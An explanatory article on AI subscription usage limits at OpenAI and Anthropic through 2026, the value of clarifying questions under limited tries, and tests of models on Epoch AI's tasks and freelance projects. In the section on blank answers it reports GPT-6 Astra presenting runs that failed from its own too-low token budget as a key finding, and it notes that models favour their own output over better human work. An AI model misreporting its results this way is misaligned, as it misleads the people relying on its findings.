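Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a fixed number of messages. OpenAI estimates that Plus subscribers can send between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or between 350 and 3,000 to the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because messages can require very different amounts of work. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says that a long-running task can use substantially more of the allowance than a short request. An agent takes many steps, and the model usually has to process the earlier text again at each one. For a subscriber who gets only five Astra messages, a request that the model misreads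 uses up a fifth of the five-hour allowance.

OpenAI tells subscribers that a task uses their allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or doesn't finish. It also advises them to check their instructions before choosing a higher reasoning setting, because more reasoning uses more of the allowance and can't supply missing information. This is good advice for vague requests, where it is tempting to respond to a bad result by running the same request again at a higher setting.

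When a user reaches the limit, Codex can usually finish its current turn, but the user can't send a correction until the limit resets unless they pay for more. Claude subscribers can also buy extra usage to continue. Waiting can increase usage in Claude, because stored project material expires after a period of inactivity. According to Anthropic, the first message after a long break then counts all of that material in full again.

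Starting a new conversation doesn't restore the allowance, but it can make what remains last longer. Anthropic suggests doing this when a user nears the limit in a long chat, because condensing the earlier messages uses extra allowance. If Codex keeps condensing a conversation without making progress, OpenAI recommends starting a new chat with a short summary of the goal and the work completed so far. This is similar to retrying with a restated request, which gave better results in the experiments with split instructions.

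### Changes from 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* described limits that reset every five hours. The Max plan offered five times the Pro plan's usage for $100 a month or twenty times for $200. Anthropic announced weekly limits at the end of July. Its *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* from that time also allowed the company to add weekly and monthly caps at its discretion.

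That autumn, many subscribers complained that they were getting far less than before. pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, a user's own record, mentions Pro subscribers who had expected 40–80 hours a week and reported getting 6–8. Some people on the largest Max plan used up their weekly allowance in three days. These reports come from people with a reason to complain, so they are poor evidence of what a typical subscriber got. Between 25 and 31 December, Anthropic doubled both limits. More complaints followed in January, after the limits had returned to half their holiday level.

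In March 2026, Anthropic made the five-hour allowance run down faster at peak times on weekdays. On 6 May, it dropped this rule for Claude Code on the Pro and Max plans and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, according to Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)* (2026) and Zenken's *Claude Usage Limits Explained* (2026). Working at quieter hours, which had helped the writer with the tax spreadsheet, no longer made the allowance last longer for these subscribers. Wombatech's list of the changes doesn't include higher weekly limits, so a heavy user could get more done in an afternoon but might run out earlier in the week.

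OpenAI also changed its limits several times. On 9 April it introduced a $100 Pro plan and revised how Codex usage worked for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to PAS7 Studio. For a time, Plus subscribers had no five-hour limit in Work and Codex. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that the limit returned in late August, but that Pro subscribers remained exempt.

Some changes benefited subscribers. When the launch of GPT-6 Astra was delayed in September, OpenAI gave eligible subscribers a saved reset on each of two days, which they could use later to refill their allowance. It also refilled everyone's allowance automatically on 7 September. But subscribers couldn't have planned around these changes either, and someone who had put off difficult work to save their allowance would have done so unnecessarily.

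In a larger change announced in November, OpenAI said that ordinary chat and Codex will share one allowance, measured in tokens, on the Plus, Pro and Business plans from December (*Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*). Chats with the fast Instant model won't count. Chat had separate limits before the change, so a developer who ran out of Codex could still discuss a bug with one of ChatGPT's stronger models, as Keverenge (2026) points out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*. OpenAI expects that most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now, but it hasn't disclosed the size of the new allowance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*, relays a company statement acknowledging that a small fraction of the heaviest users may run out sooner.

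*ChatGPT und Codex teilen sich bald ein Limit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the merged version reached a few Pro subscribers on 24 November. Two days later, OpenAI corrected a separate billing error that had undercounted GPT-6.2 usage. Subscribers could now reach their limits up to 40% faster, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. If each task counts for 1.4 times as much as before, an allowance that covered ten tasks now covers seven. At the same pace, the subscriber quoted in the headline would have run out after 28 minutes, more than four and a half hours before the limit reset.

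The two changes are easy to confuse because they came within days of each other. It is also unclear how far the merger has progressed. TechRadar described the shared allowance as already in place on 1 December, but on 5 December OpenAI still listed separate limits for Chat in its guide to Astra. OpenAI had planned to introduce the shared allowance gradually, so subscribers may temporarily have different terms.

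For Claude and for OpenAI's Work and Codex, the main limits in early December 2026 were:

| Plan | Five-hour limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro ($20 a month) | Yes | Weekly |
| Claude Max ($100 a month) | Yes, five times Pro's | Weekly, five times Pro's, plus a separate limit for the Fable model |
| Claude Ultra | None for verified accounts | Weekly |
| ChatGPT Go | No | Monthly |
| ChatGPT Plus and Business Standard | Yes | Weekly |
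| ChatGPT Pro ($100, $200 or $500 a month) | No | Weekly |

The Claude terms come from Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, *What is the Pro plan?* and general guide to limits. The limit periods for the ChatGPT plans match those in OpenAI's *How banked Codex resets work*. On both services, the cheaper paid plans generally have a five-hour limit and the most expensive ones don't, so subscribers who pay more get a larger allowance and can use it all at once.

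### Limits that users can't plan around

In the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* on OpenAI's forum, one user argues that a weekly allowance isn't really weekly if OpenAI prevents people from using it when they need it. Another, who uses Codex for only a few tasks a month, says the five-hour limit keeps them from finishing one.

A five-hour limit is hardest on people who work in bursts, so even a light user may have reason to make the second complaint. Suppose two subscribers each need eight hours of agent work a week, on a plan that allows two hours of it in every five. One spreads the work over four days and never reaches the limit. The other tries to do it all on Friday to meet a deadline and reaches the limit after two hours, having used only a quarter of what the first subscriber uses in a week.

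Planning is even harder when the sizes of the limits are undisclosed. In *Codex allowance for ChatGPT Business seats feels much less durable than Plus*, originis likes Codex but finds the Business allowance hard to rely on for work. In reply, another user suggests paying for the API instead, which costs more but is more predictable. Subscribers could measure how much a typical task uses and plan from that, but the measurement might soon be out of date. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its limits at its discretion and doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service.

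The companies' main defence is that computing capacity is scarce. If subscribers could use a week's allowance on Monday morning, the company would need enough computers to meet that peak, and many of them would be idle on Sunday. A five-hour limit spreads the demand. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux gave this reason for bringing the limit back and argued that it lets OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous. He added that new users on the Plus plan sometimes used up a whole week's allowance by accident. That could easily happen to someone who keeps retrying a vague request, and a five-hour limit would at least make them stop and reconsider it.

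Another reason for usage limits is that subscription prices are fixed. A $20 plan makes sense for a company if most subscribers send a modest number of messages, but a subscriber can run an agent all day for the same $20. Without a cap, light users would pay for heavy ones, or the price would rise for everybody.

The programmer Beck, in *Starving Genies*, doubts that scarcity explains the limits. He notes that several providers cut theirs at the same time, although they have different chips and data centres and should have run short at different times. He thinks they were showing investors a path to profit. The timing gives his view some support, but demand could have risen for all of them at once as coding agents became popular. Anthropic's decisions fit the capacity explanation better. It tightened limits at the busiest hours, which is an unlikely way to impress investors, and loosened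 them in May when it gained access to a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips. A reader who replied to Beck also noticed that the cuts had affected long agent sessions more than short requests, as we'd expect if computing cost mattered. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of capacity also has reason to show that it controls its spending.

Limited capacity justifies a cap, but it doesn't explain why subscribers can't know the cap's size. If the companies published it, users could tell whether their allowance had shrunk or a task had become larger, though they still couldn't tell in advance how many tokens a task would take. The companies would lose some freedom to cut limits quietly when demand rises, and they might be less willing to raise limits when they have spare capacity.

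The survey by Wu and colleagues counted developers who hit a limit before finishing a task. That count doesn't measure how much limits harm the finished work, since some of those developers presumably finished the next day with no harm done. A better test would compare how many tasks people completed, and how long they took, on similar projects just before and after a sudden change, such as the doubling of Claude Code's limits on 6 May. New models often arrive around the same time, so researchers would also need a comparison group whose limits hadn't changed.

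### Three tries and one question

An allowance turns a vague request into a question of how to spend a few tries. Take an invented example in which a subscriber can afford three before the next reset. The model misreads 30% of requests in the same way every time, so no number of plain retries will solve them. It reads the other 70% correctly and then has a 40% chance of success on each try. The chance that all three tries fail on one of these is 0.6³, or 21.6%. Overall, three tries solve

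0.7 × (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 55%

of requests. Ten tries solve just under 70%, which is also the ceiling.

Now suppose the subscriber spends the first of the three tries on a clarifying question that removes the misreading. Every request then has a 40% chance on each of the two remaining tries, so the subscriber solves

1 − 0.6² = 64%.

The question becomes more valuable as the allowance grows:

| Tries in the allowance | All spent on plain retries | One spent on a question |
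|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 64% |
| 5 | 65% | 87% |
| 10 | 70% | 99% |

With only one or two tries, asking is worse, because the question uses up too much of the allowance. With three, it is worse if misreadings are rare. If m is the share of requests that the model always misreads, p is the chance of success on the others and n is the number of tries, the question is worth it when

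1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1) > (1 − m) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

If a subscriber has three tries left and the model succeeds on 40% of tries when it reads the request correctly, using one try for a clarifying question improves the chance of success only if the model would otherwise misread more than about 18% of requests. On very difficult tasks, a third try can help more than the question. This happens, for example, when the model misreads 30% of requests but succeeds on less than about 10% of tries at the rest.

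The least realistic assumption is probably that one question removes every misreading. In the example, the question has to remove slightly more than half of them to be more useful than the third try. When Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini ask questions about ambiguous programming tasks, one question closed only about a quarter of the gap between the ambiguous and original wording. A model's own question could therefore easily waste a try.

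However, a question rarely uses as much of the limit as a full attempt, especially before an agent has started working. If it uses almost none, the subscriber still has all three tries and solves 78% of requests. OpenAI's exemption for Instant chats allows this in principle, since a user can discuss the request there and then give the finished version to Codex. That discussion wouldn't fix gaps that only show up in the project's files.

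The percentages also assume that the tries are independent and that the subscriber recognises a successful result. Extra tries don't help someone who can't tell and picks one at random from three plain tries, because that pick is right 28% of the time, the same as a single try. The question does help this person, since a random pick after it is right 40% of the time.

Plain retries solve at most 70% of requests, even if the subscriber waits for the usage limit to reset. At three tries per five-hour window, the tenth try comes at least 15 hours after the first, assuming the weekly allowance lasts that long. A subscriber who asks the question first uses one of the six tries in two windows and has five left for the right task, enough to solve 92% of requests.

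## Recent models on an organisation's own work

Extra tries help only if the model can eventually produce something the user would accept. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests whether models can do this on the kind of work its own staff do. Hong found in November that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82%.

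### The context of a new hire

Epoch had run a similar test in October with six models, including the slightly older GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe that test in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new hire would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task with no help from a person.

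In the experiments on incomplete instructions, researchers deliberately removed a detail. A new hire's instructions have gaps because colleagues forget how much they have learned on the job about house style, readers and what is worth publishing. A new hire can ask questions, but Epoch's models couldn't. In the Stanford shopping test, where both people and models asked questions, people found the right product more often than the typical model did.

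Epoch's staff grade the work by hand against a rubric, a list of the things they would look for in an employee's work. The score is the share of items the work meets, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks succeeded. It also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the model may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones.

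A model can easily have a high average score without fully succeeding at any task. Suppose each rubric had ten items and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten on about 14% of tasks, and over 11 such tasks it would have roughly a one in five chance of never meeting all ten. Claude Opus 5.5's audit spreadsheets showed a milder version of this, as they were mostly correct even when they failed.

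The choice of tasks also makes complete successes rarer. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, a result of "none" will apply only to the tasks that remain.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. That must be a lower bar than the employee standard, since no model met the employee standard on any task. Epoch AI regularly publishes this kind of analysis. For example, its *Our latest work* includes an estimate that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. An organisation that already checks its contractors' work could probably check and use a model's draft in the same way.

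### Blank answers reported as a finding

In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra missed a flaw in its own experiment. It had to run a pilot experiment evaluating other models, and it set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, according to Hong and colleagues.

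A blank answer of this kind shows only that the model ran out of tokens. If a model could solve 60% of the problems with enough tokens, and the token limit cut off a random 22% of its runs, it would appear to solve only about 47%. A model that reasons at greater length would lose more runs than a terse one, so the experiment might rank the two in the wrong order.

By the rough test, this was bad work rather than a misreading, because nobody who asked for the experiment would have wanted that result. But a pilot is meant to find flaws in the set-up before the main experiment, and this one exposed a flaw that the model did not recognise. Someone could reasonably say that the model had misunderstood what the pilot was for.

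A plain retry might have fixed the budget by luck. Asking the model to check that every run had finished would have been more reliable, but a user would have to suspect the problem first, and someone who read only the main findings would probably have believed them.

### Misreading the need and doing the work badly

On research tasks, the models in the November test repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

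When a model relies on its first attempt, the problem is mostly poor work. Some users want only a rough draft, but a model given an employee's task should know to check and revise. Giving it more detail about the subject wouldn't fix this, though telling it to revise might.

Missing the key findings is harder to classify, because what counts as key depends on the reader. In a report on a data centre, an investor may care most about the cost and a local official about the electricity. A model that leads with the wrong finding may have misjudged who the report is for or may not have understood the data, and the finished report looks the same in both cases. Reusing an old idea is also hard to classify, because a request for a research idea may not say that the idea has to be new to Epoch.

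The model's preference for its own work is a fault of judgement. The model may lack information about what Epoch values, or it may have that information and still rate its own writing higher. The cause hardly matters for retries, because a user who can't tell which of several attempts is best might ask the model to choose, and with this preference its choice would be unreliable.

The hardest case to separate is a graphic from the October round. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The examples contained the information the model needed, but it had to infer that much had been left out of them on purpose. It may have failed to infer this, or inferred it but been unable to choose what to cut. An example input and its correct output can settle what a short program should do, as in the mixed-list problem, but a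 folder of good charts leaves much more open to interpretation.

Giving the model the rubric along with the request would help separate the two causes. Any improvement would come from the model knowing what Epoch wanted, and the remaining errors would mostly come from the model doing the work badly. A similar step removed most of the failures in the test on company accounts, but Epoch's tasks are much longer, so the rubric alone is unlikely to have such a large effect.

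Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) offers limited evidence from an earlier trial. The researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written, about how well people had forecast AI progress. He supplied the survey questions and results and told it to look at earlier articles for the style. The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it left out some of the questions.

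Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. Claude added the graphs and links, which suggests that it could do these things once it knew he wanted them. But the text in the graphs was sometimes in the wrong place, many inaccuracies remained and new problems appeared. After reading three drafts, Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. He attributes part of the trouble to the model knowing too little about his preferences.

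Restarting didn't help with another of Ho's tasks, moving a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy all the text at once, so it copied one block at a time. When Ho restarted it, it scrolled down the page and read the text from screenshots instead, which was even slower. The request was already clear, so a new conversation couldn't add a missing requirement. These models date from February 2026 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

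### Freelance projects with a written brief

The Remote Labor Index tests models on work that somebody has already specified in writing. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for paying clients on Upwork. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That averages $600 per project.

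Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain how the index works. An agent gets a prompt based on the client's original brief, along with any files it needs, such as photographs or floor plans. It has one chance to produce the finished work. Human raters then judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as what the freelancer delivered.

Most of the projects involve images, video, sound or 3D models, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs from different angles. That took the freelancer 60 hours. Another asked for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, which took 30 hours.

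The best results have risen quickly:

| Date | Agent or model | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 16% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is an increase from 6 acceptable results to about 99. For July, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

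Some of the increase came from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in the first tests had only an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The index's developers later allowed much more time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. They improved the harness again for the July results. Better models clearly account for a large part of the rise too, as comparisons within the same set of results show. In July, Fable 5 scored about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which got 8.3%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both got about 21%.

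### Complete briefs and unstated standards

The rise shows that models have become much better at long projects when the brief is complete. Reviewers had checked that each project's instructions and materials were complete, so the results don't measure whether models have become equally good at working out what a vague brief leaves out. A client with only a rough idea for an earbud advert would first have to decide on the five animations.

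The early failures on the index also look more like poor work than misread requests. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues reported that 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Reducing such failures could raise the score a lot without making a model better at understanding its client.

The raters are also told to judge as a reasonable client would. This is sensible, since the original clients aren't available, but it hides some misreadings. If a brief asks for several interior designs for an apartment, and the client hates dark wood but hasn't said so, a rater might accept a dark wooden kitchen that the client would reject. At Epoch, the graders belong to the organisation that wanted the work, so they can penalise a result that would suit somebody else.

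The missing instructions may well contribute to the gap between success on 41.3% of freelance projects and on none of Epoch's tasks, but too much else differs between the two tests to know how much. A freelancer's work can have flaws, so a model can match it without being perfect, whereas Epoch's standard requires a model to satisfy every item on the rubric. The freelance projects are also mostly visual, while Epoch's tasks are mostly research. Isolating the effect of the instructions would require giving the same models the same projects, once with a full brief and once with a vague one, and having the original client grade the results.

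Epoch's standard is also stricter than what its staff face. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments on his drafts, while the models in October had to produce acceptable work on their own in one attempt. An employee's first draft might not meet every item either.

One organisation's test can show whether it can hand over particular tasks, but it is a poor guide to which model is best for everyone. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, although they are roughly level on its index of general benchmarks, where Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 tasks, from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but considered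 it bad at software engineering.

Ho recommends that people in other fields test models on their own tasks, and he spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each of his. An organisation could start with work it has already finished and list what an acceptable result must contain before it sees the model's version. Running each task several times, with and without that list in the request, would show whether the model's failures come from chance, missing instructions or a lack of skill.
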